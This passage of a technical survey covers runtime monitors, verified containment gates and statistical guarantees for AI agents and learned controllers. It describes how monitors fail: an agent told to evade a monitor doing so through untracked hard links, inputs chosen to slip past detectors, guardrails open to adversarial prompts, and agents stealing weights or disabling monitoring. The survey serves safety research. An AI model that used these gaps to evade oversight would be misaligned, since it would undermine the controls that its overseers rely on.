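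Monitors that can hold actions back and release them later can enforce somewhat more. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the example of a rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. A monitor that can delay actions can hold the payment until the agent issues the confirmation, then release both, so no payment goes out without a confirmation. A gate that must decide immediately cannot enforce this rule. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it obstructs agents that would have confirmed. Ray proved that, like Schneider's monitors, such a gate can enforce only safety properties, even if it can replace one action with another.

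Holding an action back works only if the agent can carry on without its result. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor for present-day agents that keeps file changes in a staging area and delays outgoing messages until it has cleared them. If the agent needs a reply to continue, it has to wait too.

A gate that refuses every action satisfies any of these policies. In *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, Gopinath (2026) therefore wants a specification to state both what a system may do and what it must still be able to do.

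### How containment verification works

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, turn this idea into a machine-checked proof about an agent framework, which serves as the containment layer. They compare it to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when active control fails. The method has five steps:

1. Developers define a fixed type of action, which lists the kinds of request the model can make and the arguments each one takes.
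2. They write a policy about boundary events, the effects that leave the framework. The policy can refer to the action, its arguments, the event and the state of the system, but not to the meaning of the model's text.
3. In the proof, they replace the model with a procedure that has no code and may return any action of the fixed type.
4. They prove that, whatever the procedure returns, the gate emits only events that the policy permits. A rejected action produces an event with no effect.
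5. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, checks the proof and translates the verified code into Python.

The empty procedure stands in for every possible model. Even a confused model, a model controlled by an attacker or a much more capable future model can only return actions of the fixed type, and the proof covers every such action.

The soundness theorem concerns two descriptions of the gate, a short specification of what a safe gate does and a detailed model of how the actual gate works. It makes two assumptions:

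- **The specification is safe.** For every possible sequence of actions, each of its steps complies with the policy.
- **The detailed model follows the specification.** Each step it can take matches a step in the specification for the same action, and if the specification's step is safe, the matching step is safe too.

The theorem then guarantees that every step of the detailed model complies with the policy, whatever chooses the actions. The proof starts with any run of the detailed model and uses the second assumption to build, step by step, a matching run of the specification with the same actions. The matching run is safe by the first assumption, so the original run is safe too. As in the Black-Box Simplex theorem, the proof does not depend on how the learned component chooses its actions.

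### From the proof to the deployed system

Dafny checks both assumptions, but they concern a model of the gate. Applying the result to a deployed agent also requires the assumption, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, that every external effect available to the agent passes through the gate and corresponds to an event in the model. If the agent can also open a network connection directly, the theorem is still true, but the agent can send data anywhere.

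Schneider had already pointed out that this assumption takes a lot of work to satisfy. A rule against sending messages is effective only if engineers have found every way to send one, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) has a similar theorem for a gate with a finite list of actions, which also assumes that every action goes through the gate.

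Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used agent frameworks. In five of them, a pause for human approval stopped only one branch of the agent's work, so an action in a parallel branch could take effect while the person was still deciding. Khan built an external gate that blocked these actions in tests, but its guarantee also depends on every effect passing through it.

The assumption is harder to maintain when agents pick up new tools as they run. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) shows that no procedure can decide in advance, for every possible tool, whether it will attempt a forbidden effect. The gate can still block the attempt if the tool runs inside a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only way out is through the gate.

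Engineers usually rely on auditing and testing to establish that a sandbox is secure. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that let programs gain privileges they should not have and went undiscovered for nearly a decade. If a verified gate runs on a computer with such a flaw, its proof is valid but rests on a false premise, as it does when a verified switch receives the wrong position for its aircraft.

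### The PocketFlow demonstration

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents. The gate accepts four types of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside its workspace folder, call only approved tools, and take at most a set number of steps. All three rules are safety properties in Schneider's sense.

Writing the specifications and proofs by hand would have been slow, so they had language models write them and Dafny check them. A language model given the gate's code may write a specification that merely describes that code, so the code satisfies it trivially. To prevent this, they withheld the code from the model when it wrote the safety conditions. They tested two agent workflows, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions, each with and without this restriction, in four runs. Dafny verified every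 path through both workflows, in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. When they gave the resulting Python program a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

One of the four runs nevertheless left a gap. In the document workflow, the agent was supposed to read only documents on an approved list. The template for the safety conditions had a place for tool calls and approved tools, but not for documents. The language model that could not see the code treated each document as a tool call, so the proof checked documents against a list. The language model that could see the code distinguished documents from tool calls and left the record of tool calls empty. The condition "every tool call is on the approved list" was then true because there were no tool calls, and nothing restricted which documents the agent could read.

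Dafny accepted this proof, and the specification passed three automatic quality checks, including one designed to catch vacuous specifications. Moon and Varshney found the gap by comparing the runs, and they propose a further check that each safety condition applies to at least one reachable case. The gap is an example of the kind of specification flaw that Littlewood and Rushby want assessors to allow for. The demonstration is also small, and Moon and Varshney acknowledge that it is still an open question whether the method can handle a framework with dozens of action types.

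### Narrow lists and general-purpose shells

The strength of the guarantee depends on which actions the list excludes. An agent that can only read files in one folder cannot email them to anyone. *NOMOS* (2026) tested a gate of this narrow kind, which applies fixed rules to each tool call that would change something. The agent attempted the attacker's call in 122 of 288 standard tests and in 61 of 144 tests with attacks adapted to the defence, and the gate blocked the call every time.

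A language model had translated written policies into some of those rules, and the gate protects only to the extent that the translation is correct. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) observes that such systems generally leave the translation to a language model without validating the result, so nothing guarantees that the policy itself is correct.

An agent with access to a shell, the program that runs typed commands on a computer, is at the other extreme. A single shell command can start a script that deletes files, changes settings and contacts other machines. If "run a shell command" is one of the permitted actions, the theorem still holds, but it rules out almost nothing. Moon and Varshney concede this limitation, which is serious because coding agents do much of their work through a shell.

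*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) offers a way around this problem by checking what a command does instead of its text. The system runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and holds its network traffic. It translates these records into 11 abstract actions, such as read, copy and upload, and checks them against a policy. If the policy permits every action, the system makes the changes permanent. Otherwise it discards them.

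The system also tracks where data has gone. Suppose a company's inventory is sensitive and a status report is public. The agent may upload the report. If it then copies the inventory into the report, the report becomes sensitive too, and the gate refuses the upload command it allowed earlier. Schneider had shown that no halting monitor can exactly enforce a ban on information flowing from one place to another, because whether information flowed depends on what would have happened in other runs. Sistla and colleagues enforce a stricter rule. If a program reads one file and then writes to another, their system assumes that data passed from the first to the second.

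They used Lean, another proof checker, to prove seven properties of their policy, including that secret data never leaves the local network. On recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents, the system blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. A monitor based on a language model caught 91.6% of the same attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs.

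These results largely answer the objection about shells, with two reservations. First, the proof applies to the abstract actions, and only testing supports the translation of real commands into those actions. In an early version, an agent instructed to evade the monitor succeeded in 40% of attempts, partly because the system did not track hard links, which give one file several names. After two rounds of repairs, no attempts succeeded, which is good evidence but not a proof. Second, Sistla and colleagues refined the policy using benchmark runs, so it may perform less well on new tasks.

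### Harm that no list of actions describes

Those 344 attacks exclude an important group, the runs that can be assessed only by examining their content. Sistla and colleagues estimate that these make up 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other. For example, an agent with permission to edit a program can insert a security hole using only permitted actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a general gap between checking that each action is safe and ensuring that the whole task is safe, and finds no current system that closes it reliably at scale.

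Ray illustrates the boundary with an assistant that handles email and payments under three rules. It must not transfer more than a set amount to any recipient in a day, send anything after the user withdraws its access, or email personal information to anyone outside an approved list. A gate can enforce the transfer limit by adding up the amounts, and the access rule by recording when the user withdraws access. Enforcing the rule about personal information requires reading each email and deciding whether it contains any. In practice another learned component does this, so the guarantee for that rule becomes probabilistic, as it does when a network supplies an aircraft's position.

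Other harms involve no forbidden effect. An agent can give false medical advice or persuade a user to make a bad investment entirely through its replies. *Kairos* explicitly excludes harm in an agent's replies to its user from its scope, and Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from theirs. A gate could block every reply, but then the agent could not answer questions.

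Moon and Varshney reply that they always intended developers to combine containment with sandboxing, which limits the damage from faults below the gate, and with training and monitoring methods that address what the model says. They limit their claim to harms that require a forbidden effect. These include some of the gravest harms, such as stealing a model's weights, making irreversible payments or disabling the systems that monitor the agent. For these, a narrow list of permitted actions and a gate that nothing can bypass support a deterministic guarantee. For harmful content, developers still need a way to measure how often their other defences fail.

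## The view that a statistical monitor can bound the failure rate

Engineers can usually collect examples of a network getting a task right and wrong, even when nobody can write down a rule for a verified switch or gate to enforce. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) proposes building a monitor from these examples and claiming a statistical guarantee for the network and the monitor together.

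Supporters of this approach accept that the monitor will miss some dangerous errors, and try to prove a limit on how often it does. The proof needs no model of the network, so it works as well for a language model with billions of weights as for a small image network. It also holds for any score the monitor might compute, and about a hundred examples can be enough to give a useful limit. Supporters can add that the deterministic approaches often need such a limit too, as when a verified switch gets an aircraft's position from a neural network that processes camera images.

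### Deriving the miss bound

The basic argument comes from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that rank a new case among recorded ones. Engineers set the alarm threshold as follows:

1. They collect n recorded dangerous errors, such as images from which the taxiing network badly misjudged the aircraft's position.
2. They compute the monitor's score for each one. A higher score is meant to indicate a worse estimate.
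3. They sort the scores and take the k-th lowest as the threshold.
4. In use, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the score is at or above the threshold.

Suppose the network makes a new dangerous error. The monitor misses it only if the error's score is below the k-th lowest recorded score. In that case, fewer than k recorded scores are lower than the new one, so the new score is among the k lowest of all n + 1 scores.

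The next step needs an assumption called exchangeability, that the new error and the recorded ones could be swapped without changing their joint distribution. The new score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its chance of being among the k lowest is k in n + 1. Ties between scores can only make a miss less likely. This gives the bound:

> Probability that the monitor misses the next dangerous error ≤ k ÷ (n + 1)

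With 99 recorded errors and a threshold at the fifth-lowest score, the bound is 5 ÷ 100, or 5%. If the engineers lower the threshold to the lowest recorded score, the bound falls to 1%, the smallest that 99 examples can support unless the monitor alarms on everything. At that threshold, the monitor catches all 99 recorded errors, but it will miss the next error if that error scores lower than all of them, and by symmetry the chance of that is 1 in 100.

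### What the 5% averages over

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. A team that happens to record 99 unusually obvious errors will set its threshold too high, and its monitor will miss more than 5% of later errors. Another team may happen to record unusually subtle errors and end up with a monitor that misses fewer than 5%.

If the errors are independent draws and no scores tie, the true miss rate of a team's monitor follows a beta distribution. With 99 errors and the threshold set at the fifth-lowest score, this distribution has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. About 44% of teams would have a monitor that misses more than 5% of dangerous errors.

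| Threshold, with 99 recorded errors | Average miss rate | Miss rate that 95% of teams stay below |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 1% | 3.0% |
| Second-lowest | 2% | 4.7% |
| Fifth-lowest | 5% | 9.0% |
| Tenth-lowest | 10% | 15.3% |

A team that wants to be 95% confident of missing no more than 5% of errors should therefore use the second-lowest score and accept more false alarms. It needs at least 59 recorded errors to make such a claim. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points out that statisticians used ranked scores and minimum sample sizes in this way before anyone monitored language models.

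The figure is also an average over kinds of error. Suppose 4% of dangerous errors happen in snow, and the monitor misses all of those but only 1% of the others. Its overall miss rate is just under 5%, so the bound holds even though the monitor is useless in snow. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in software agents. Text from an untrusted web page can legitimately influence the body of an email but should never determine the recipient, and a single error rate for the whole action can hide frequent failures in the recipient field. The paper sets a separate threshold and risk limit for each kind of field, which requires enough recorded examples of each kind.

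### Which error the calibration bounds

Engineers can use the same method on normal data. If they take 99 images on which the network performed well and set the alarm to sound only above the fifth-highest score, the next normal image has at most a 5% chance of causing a false alarm. This guarantee is valid, but it does not limit misses.

A monitor could ignore the image and use a random number between 0 and 1 as its score. If it is calibrated on normal images to a false-alarm rate of 5%, it alarms on 5% of all images, including the dangerous ones, so it misses 95% of dangerous errors. If it is calibrated on dangerous errors to a miss rate of 5%, it alarms on 95% of all images, and the aircraft hardly moves. The bound holds in both cases, so a useless score does not break the guarantee, but it makes the other error rate very high.

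When a developer reports a "calibrated" monitor with a "5% error guarantee", readers first need to know what data the developer used to calibrate it. Normal data are far more common than data from dangerous errors. If the network makes a dangerous error on 1 run in 1,000, recording 99 of them takes about 99,000 runs, while 99 normal runs may take a day. Engineers can produce errors faster by testing in bad weather, but the bound then applies to errors in that mix of weather.

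### Fallback-safe predictive control

The monitor that Sinha and colleagues added to the taxiing aircraft is calibrated on faults, so their guarantee limits how often the monitor misses a fault. They count a fault whenever the network's estimate is off by more than the controller can tolerate.

A run contains hundreds of similar images, so their scores are not independent. Sinha and colleagues therefore take only one score from each recorded run, at the moment of its first fault. An alarm at or before that moment counts as early enough, because the controller's reserve plan still works then. Under this definition, checking every image can't increase the miss rate, but it gives the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm.

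Their bound has three terms:

> Probability of a miss ≤ δ + 1 ÷ (number of recorded faults + 1) + difference between recorded and new faults

The first term, δ, is the risk tolerance the engineers choose. With 99 recorded faults and a δ of 5%, the alarm sounds when a score is at or above the fifth-lowest score among those faults, as in the derivation above.

The second term allows for rounding, because the threshold has to be a whole number of places up the ranking. With 99 faults and a δ of 4.5%, the rule rounds 4.5 up to 5 and sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, which gives a miss rate of up to 5%. With this many faults, rounding never adds more than one percentage point. Because of this term, engineers need more than 19 recorded faults for a total of 5%, and runs without a fault don't count.

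The third term is the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the most their probabilities for any one event can differ. Both distributions cover the aircraft's true state, its estimated state and the anomaly score at the first fault. Suppose 10% of faults in use are of a kind that never occurred in the recorded runs, and the rest match. The distance is then 10%, and a bound of 6% rises to 16%. Sinha and colleagues say that nobody can bound this term tightly without further assumptions.

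They do show how to make it zero. The mix of environments has to stay the same. The engineers also have to record the calibration runs with the same controller and use the aircraft's true position to trigger the fallback at the first fault. The controller matters because it influences where the aircraft is when the network fails. A simulator provides the true position, but on a real runway the engineers would need an accurate independent instrument to measure it.

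This sum is a cautious limit on the aircraft's risk over a whole run because it allows for a fault on every run. If faults occur on only one run in ten, the risk from misses is about a tenth as large.

Sinha and colleagues recorded 100 calibration runs in the simulator and tested the system on 900 more. Every run began in clear conditions, and the type, severity and starting time of the bad weather varied at random. The miss rate stayed within the bound at every tolerance they tried, and the false-alarm rate was close to zero for tolerances as low as 5%. At a tolerance of 10%, the aircraft never broke its limits. In more than 80% of the runs where the fallback came on, the aircraft would have failed without it.

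The result on misses was expected from the theorem, because the test runs came from the same distribution as the calibration runs. The low false-alarm rate is more informative, because no theorem implied it. It shows that the autoencoder's score separated good estimates from bad ones well, at least in this simulator and for these kinds of weather.

The guarantee also depends on the controller's reserve plan, which does not use the camera and always begins with the same command as the normal plan. Sinha and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated drone that had to cross a busy road. The drone slowed down and kept a landing place on the near side within reach until it had a plan for landing on the far side. A simpler controller, which looked for a landing place only after the camera failed, had to land on the road. Sinha and colleagues gave the drone a perfect monitor, so the simulation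 tested only the planning.

### Conformal risk control for language models

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies similar mathematics to stopping a language model partway through an answer. After each step, a second model called a verifier estimates the probability that the answer is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a threshold.

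They set the threshold by conformal risk control, which extends the ranking argument to other measures of loss, provided the loss only rises or only falls as the threshold increases. To limit false alarms to 5% with 99 recorded safe answers, they choose the highest threshold that stops no more than 4 of them. Counting the next answer as a possible fifth gives 5 ÷ 100, or 5%. They also test a stricter version that holds with high confidence for the particular calibration set, as in the last column of the table above.

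Their main experiments calibrate on safe answers and therefore limit false alarms. Both versions kept to their limits. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the work, gives the share of unsafe answers that the monitor caught when the false-alarm limit was 20%:

| What the monitor checked | Unsafe answers caught |
|---|---|
| Mathematical solutions by Mistral-7B | about 80% |
| Mathematical solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 75% |
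| Harmful replies, with a verifier trained on similar data | almost 99.5% |
| Harmful conversations, with a general-purpose safety filter | 32% |

The guarantee is the same in all four rows, but the miss rate ranges from less than 1% to 68%. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 20% of answers would catch 20% of the unsafe ones, so the monitor in the last row is only a little better than chance.

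In an appendix, Schirmer and colleagues reverse the calibration, using recorded unsafe answers to the mathematical problems to choose the lowest threshold that keeps misses within the limit. The miss rate stayed within the limit, but strict limits caused many false alarms, especially for Claude Haiku 4.5. They know of no other monitoring tool for language models that guarantees a miss rate.

They also tried a score that needs less computation, the lowest probability the language model gave to any word or word fragment it wrote in each step. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, monitors using this score caught about half of the wrong solutions, while those using the verifier caught more than 90%. It would take a separate experiment to find out whether a network's internal activations would do better.

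One of the rival monitors in the comparison exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. This monitor, a version of a method called e-valuator, combines evidence from all the steps so far. Its proof assumes that the engineers know how likely each sequence of scores is for right and wrong answers. In practice they have to estimate this from data, so the proof does not automatically cover the statistic that the software computes. Errors in the estimates probably explain the failure.

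When an agent takes actions, an alarm can come after it has already done some damage. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits the harm instead of the miss rate. The method records the harm an agent causes before the monitor stops it, and calibrates the stopping rule to keep the expected harm within a set limit. Late alarms then count in proportion to the damage they allow. The guarantee assumes that new tasks are exchangeable with the recorded ones, and covers only the kinds of harm that the developers chose to record.

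### Monitors of learned certificates

Two groups published monitors in October 2026 that check a safety proof instead of a network's estimates. The proof uses a barrier certificate, a function that assigns a number to every state of the system. The number is never negative, it is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and on average it does not rise from one step to the next. If the number starts at 0.01, the system has at most a 1% chance of ever becoming unsafe.

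The reason is easiest to see with a gambler who starts with £1, never borrows, and plays only fair or unfavourable games. By Ville's inequality, the gambler's chance of ever reaching £100 is at most 1 in 100. If it were higher, stopping at £100 would leave the gambler with more than £1 on average, which such games do not allow.

Engineers can train a network to find a barrier certificate, but the certificate may fail on the real system, where its value may rise on average. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test for this while the system runs. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, do the same for a wider family of certificates, including some that prove a system will reach its target.

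Both monitors place imaginary bets against the certificate. Each starts with a wealth of 1 and at every step stakes part of it on a larger rise than the certificate allows. While the certificate is valid, no betting strategy makes a profit on average. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so a monitor that raises its alarm at 20 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole run. A threshold calibrated on single images gives no such limit, because every new image is another chance for a false alarm. The betting method also needs no calibration set.

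Giacobbe and colleagues describe a robot climbing a hill, which at each step either moves forward or slips back by the same distance. The certificate is valid as long as the robot slips on no more than a quarter of its steps, on average. Their monitor scores each slip as +3/4 and each forward step as −1/4. Suppose it always stakes 40% of its wealth. A slip then multiplies the wealth by 1.3 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.9, so at a slip rate of a quarter the wealth doesn't grow on average. If the robot starts slipping on half of its steps, the wealth typically grows by about 8% a step and takes about 40 steps to reach the alarm threshold of 20. Even if the monitor staked everything and the robot slipped every time, the alarm would take six steps to trigger.

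Both methods therefore limit false alarms but not misses. Giacobbe and colleagues guarantee their monitor's false-alarm rate but make only an empirical claim about its accuracy. In their experiments, the monitor detected invalid certificates effectively, and it detected local problems better when its bets gave more weight to recent observations and nearby states. Cao and colleagues stress that an alarm is evidence against the certificate, not a prediction that the system is about to become unsafe. A sudden failure can cause harm before enough evidence builds up to raise an alarm, and a system with a valid certificate can still fail by chance.

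The alarms can still be useful. Cao and colleagues used their monitor to trigger a prepared intervention on a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and instructions into movements. Fewer runs became unsafe, and the checks took only 0.43 milliseconds a step. Engineers can make the monitor respond faster early in a run, but this weakens the limit on false alarms.

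### The monitor as an imperfect sensor

Kaczmarek's *A neuromorphic safety monitor for verifiable runtime assurance in stochastic control loops* (*Neurocomputing*, 2026) starts from the monitor's measured performance. Al-Eryani, in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), explains that Kaczmarek treats the monitor as a sensor whose miss rate, false-alarm rate and distribution of detection delays are known. Kaczmarek uses these to derive a limit on the probability of failure over a fixed period.

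In a simplified example, suppose the network makes one dangerous error every 100 hours on average, the monitor misses 5% of these errors, and 2% of its alarms come too late for the fallback. Adding the two percentages gives a cautious limit of 7% on the share of dangerous errors that the system fails to handle. In 10 hours, the expected number of dangerous errors is 0.1, and the expected number left unhandled is at most 0.1 × 0.07, or 0.007. The probability of at least one such failure is therefore no more than 0.7%. Over 100 hours, this limit rises to 7%, so such a limit means little without the period it covers.

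The delay includes the time needed to gather evidence as well as computing time. Kaczmarek, in *Verifiable Control and Calibrated Trust in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents for Safety-Critical Applications*, describes a rule-based safety supervisor that usually completes its check in 0.35 milliseconds. The betting monitor in the robot example might compute each step as quickly, but it would still need about 40 steps of evidence.

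This approach limits the risk of failure only if the measured miss rate is reliable. A monitor that missed 5 of 99 recorded errors has a measured rate of about 5%, but its true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%, so a cautious engineer would use the higher figure. Al-Eryani also points out that the calculation assumes random errors. An attacker can choose inputs that the monitor will miss, so a rate measured on random errors doesn't apply to attacks.

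### When a latent monitor bounds failure

These arguments apply to any score, including a latent statistic computed from a network's activations. A monitor that uses one limits the rate of a stated harm if all of the following are true:

1. The definition of a dangerous error includes every error of the network that can lead to the harm.
2. The engineers set the threshold from recorded dangerous errors, or measure the miss rate on them. They label the errors correctly and do not select them by score.
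3. The next dangerous error is exchangeable with the recorded ones. Each recorded score comes from a separate run, conditions in use match those of the recorded runs, and nobody chooses inputs to get past the monitor.
4. The engineers fix the network and the statistic before calibration and do not change them afterwards. If they try ten statistics on the same 99 errors and keep the best, they have to correct for that choice.
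5. They have enough recorded errors. An average miss rate of ε needs at least 1/ε − 1 of them, and a claim about one particular monitor needs more.
6. They count an alarm as a miss if it leaves the fallback too little time.
7. After a timely alarm, the switch and the fallback work, or the engineers have a separate limit on how often they fail.
8. The engineers have an upper limit on how often dangerous errors occur, or assume one on every run.

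The accounting rule for the taxiing aircraft then turns these rates into a limit on the rate of harm.

The third condition is the hardest to maintain. In one set of tests in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), the data changed after calibration, and standard conformal risk control and an adaptive method exceeded their limits on 14 of 16 runs. The fourth condition is a practical disadvantage compared with runtime assurance, because engineers have to recalibrate the monitor after retraining the network, which changes its activations.

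## The view that no external monitor can rule out every failure

Sceptics of external monitoring argue that a monitor can fail even if its code is correct, its threshold well calibrated and its fallback reliable, because it can respond only to the readings it receives. If a safe situation and a dangerous one produce the same readings, the monitor has to respond to both in the same way, so it either misses the danger or interrupts safe operation. The argument requires no assumptions about neural networks, and more computing power or calibration data would not solve the problem.

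### Two runway scenes with the same statistic

Suppose a taxiing aircraft's monitor reads one latent statistic, the distance between the network's current activations and those from training. In a safe scene, the aircraft is on the centreline in slightly unusual light. The network correctly estimates that it is 0 metres from the line, and the statistic is 3.2. In a dangerous scene, the aircraft is 6 metres to one side, following a strip of fresh tar that the network mistakes for the centreline. The network again estimates 0 metres, and the statistic is again 3.2.

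A threshold of 3.2 or lower stops the aircraft in both scenes, and a higher one lets it continue in both. A more complicated rule has the same problem, because its input is also the same in both scenes. Adding the network's position estimate to the readings doesn't help, since the estimate is 0 metres in both. If the monitor sounded the alarm at random 70% of the time when it read 3.2, it would interrupt the safe scene 70% of the time and miss the dangerous one 30% of the time. The two error rates add up to 100% whatever percentage is chosen.

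Real readings vary from image to image, so two scenes usually produce overlapping readings, not identical ones. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, proved a theorem that covers this case too. Applied to the two scenes, it gives:

> Miss rate in the dangerous scene + false-alarm rate in the safe scene ≥ 1 − d

Here d is the total variation distance between the readings in the two scenes. The monitor lets the aircraft continue on some set of readings, and the probability of that set differs between the scenes by at most d. The probability that the aircraft continues is therefore at most d higher in the safe scene than in the dangerous one, which rearranges to the inequality. If d is 80%, the two error rates add up to at least 20%. A monitor that misses the dangerous scene only 1% of the time must then interrupt the safe one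 at least 19% of the time.

The sceptics' argument applies only if the readings stay alike until the fallback can no longer help. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, describes an error that an observer cannot see but that later triggers a recovery mode the observer can see. Similarly, the tar strip may end after a few metres, and a sudden jump in the network's estimates may then reveal the mistake.

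Two different images can easily produce the same latent statistic. A distance, for example, reduces many activations to a single number, so many different patterns lie at the same distance from the training data. The activations themselves may also have lost the relevant information. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that these monitors test whether an input produces unusual activations, not whether the input itself is unfamiliar. If the network's features do not separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, some errors will remain however well engineers tune the monitor.

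*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves that supervised training on data from a single domain, such as one kind of satellite image, produces internal representations with no information about the features that identify the domain. It proposes computing the score from a representation that keeps this information. The monitor that Sinha and colleagues added to the taxiing aircraft avoids the problem similarly, because its autoencoder takes the camera image itself as its input.

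The same-readings argument shows what follows if a matching pair of situations exists, but not that one exists for a given aircraft and set of instruments. Sceptics therefore also cite theorems showing that, for broad classes of problem, no method succeeds in every case.

### Learning to recognise unfamiliar inputs

Many latent monitors look for unfamiliar inputs, where developers hope the network's errors are concentrated. Developers usually have only familiar examples to train the monitor on, since nobody can collect every kind of unfamiliar input in advance. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any algorithm can learn to tell the two apart from familiar examples alone. They call the task learnable if the algorithm's error approaches that of the best available detector as the number of examples grows. This must hold for every combination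 of familiar and unfamiliar data in a stated collection.

They proved that the task is not learnable if the collection includes every possible combination. The difficulty comes from inputs that could be either familiar or unfamiliar. Whether a detector should accept such an input depends on how common unfamiliar inputs will be in use, which cannot be estimated from training data that contain none of them.

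Fang and colleagues proved that learning can fail even when no input could be of both kinds. In that case, detectors built from standard fully connected networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera meets this condition because it has a limited number of pixels and brightness levels, but it can produce so many images that the result gives engineers little practical reassurance.

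Choosing a better threshold does not solve the problem either. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives similar impossibility results for a measure that involves no threshold, the chance that a familiar input scores higher than an unfamiliar one. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) allows detectors of any complexity and lets the amount of training data depend on the problem. The task is still impossible if the only assumption is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, because any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many ways of dividing the two.

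These theorems rule out a universal detector, but a particular detector may still work well on a particular runway. They also concern unfamiliarity, which is only a proxy for danger, because a network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and make an error on a familiar one.

### Filters for prompts

Developers of language models use guardrails, such as filters and classifiers, to block requests for harmful material. Vassilev (2025), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proved a theorem about such guardrails and concluded from it that no finite set of them withstands every adversarial prompt. The magazine IEEE Security & Privacy published the article, *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, in May 2026.

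The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement of arithmetic. It runs as follows:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding a harmless sentence.
2. For a prompt x and a number n, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
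3. Suppose a checker could verify the statement for one of them. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found a verified case, and output that prompt.
4. This search program is short, because writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits. For large n, it has fewer than n bits and outputs x, which contradicts the verified statement.

The checker can therefore never verify such a statement, even when it is true. But the statement is about the length of programs, and a filter can block x without verifying the statement. A filter that refuses every prompt is finite and lets nothing harmful through, and one that blocks every prompt containing a certain word enforces that rule perfectly. The theorem therefore supports the conclusion about guardrails only if the filter must let acceptable requests through and the policy depends on what a request means.

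Vassilev's examples of ambiguous language supply much of what is missing, and they don't depend on any logic about program lengths. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. A filter that reads only this sentence can't tell them apart, so it must either let the thief's request through or block the historian's and the student's too.

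A second theorem covers prompts of limited length, which real systems require. The limits still allow too many prompts for anyone to test them all. Neither proof gives a method for finding a prompt that works, so defenders can still try to make the search hard. In its announcement of the result, NIST reports Vassilev's advice to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails continuously, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

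### Rulebooks for programs

A gatekeeper that approves programs before they run may fail even when nothing is hidden from it. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that can read all of the code and has unlimited time. Each approval must rest on finite evidence that a machine can check. Pérez-Acle proves that no rulebook meeting this requirement can approve every program that never performs a forbidden action without also approving one that does.

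Consider a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not settled. More generally, a program can attempt any computation and misbehave when the computation finishes. By Turing's halting theorem, no procedure can confirm every case in which a computation will never finish. A gatekeeper can confirm that a program is unsafe by running it until it misbehaves, but it cannot infer from the program's good behavior so far that the next step will be safe.

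Every sound rulebook also fails to approve some safe program about as long as the rulebook itself. This program searches for evidence that would lead the rulebook to approve it, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. A sound rulebook can never approve this program, so the search never succeeds and the program never does harm.

A limit on running time makes the question answerable in principle. But a checker that is always right must run for about the full time limit on some programs, so in the worst case it is no faster than running the program in a sandbox.

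Such cases are rare unless someone constructs them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. A test that ran each program for 128 steps caught every program that the study could show was unsafe. The theorem also limits only approval given before a program runs. It does not apply to a gate that blocks the forbidden action when a running program attempts it, as Schneider's monitors do.

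### When an attacker controls some of the measurements

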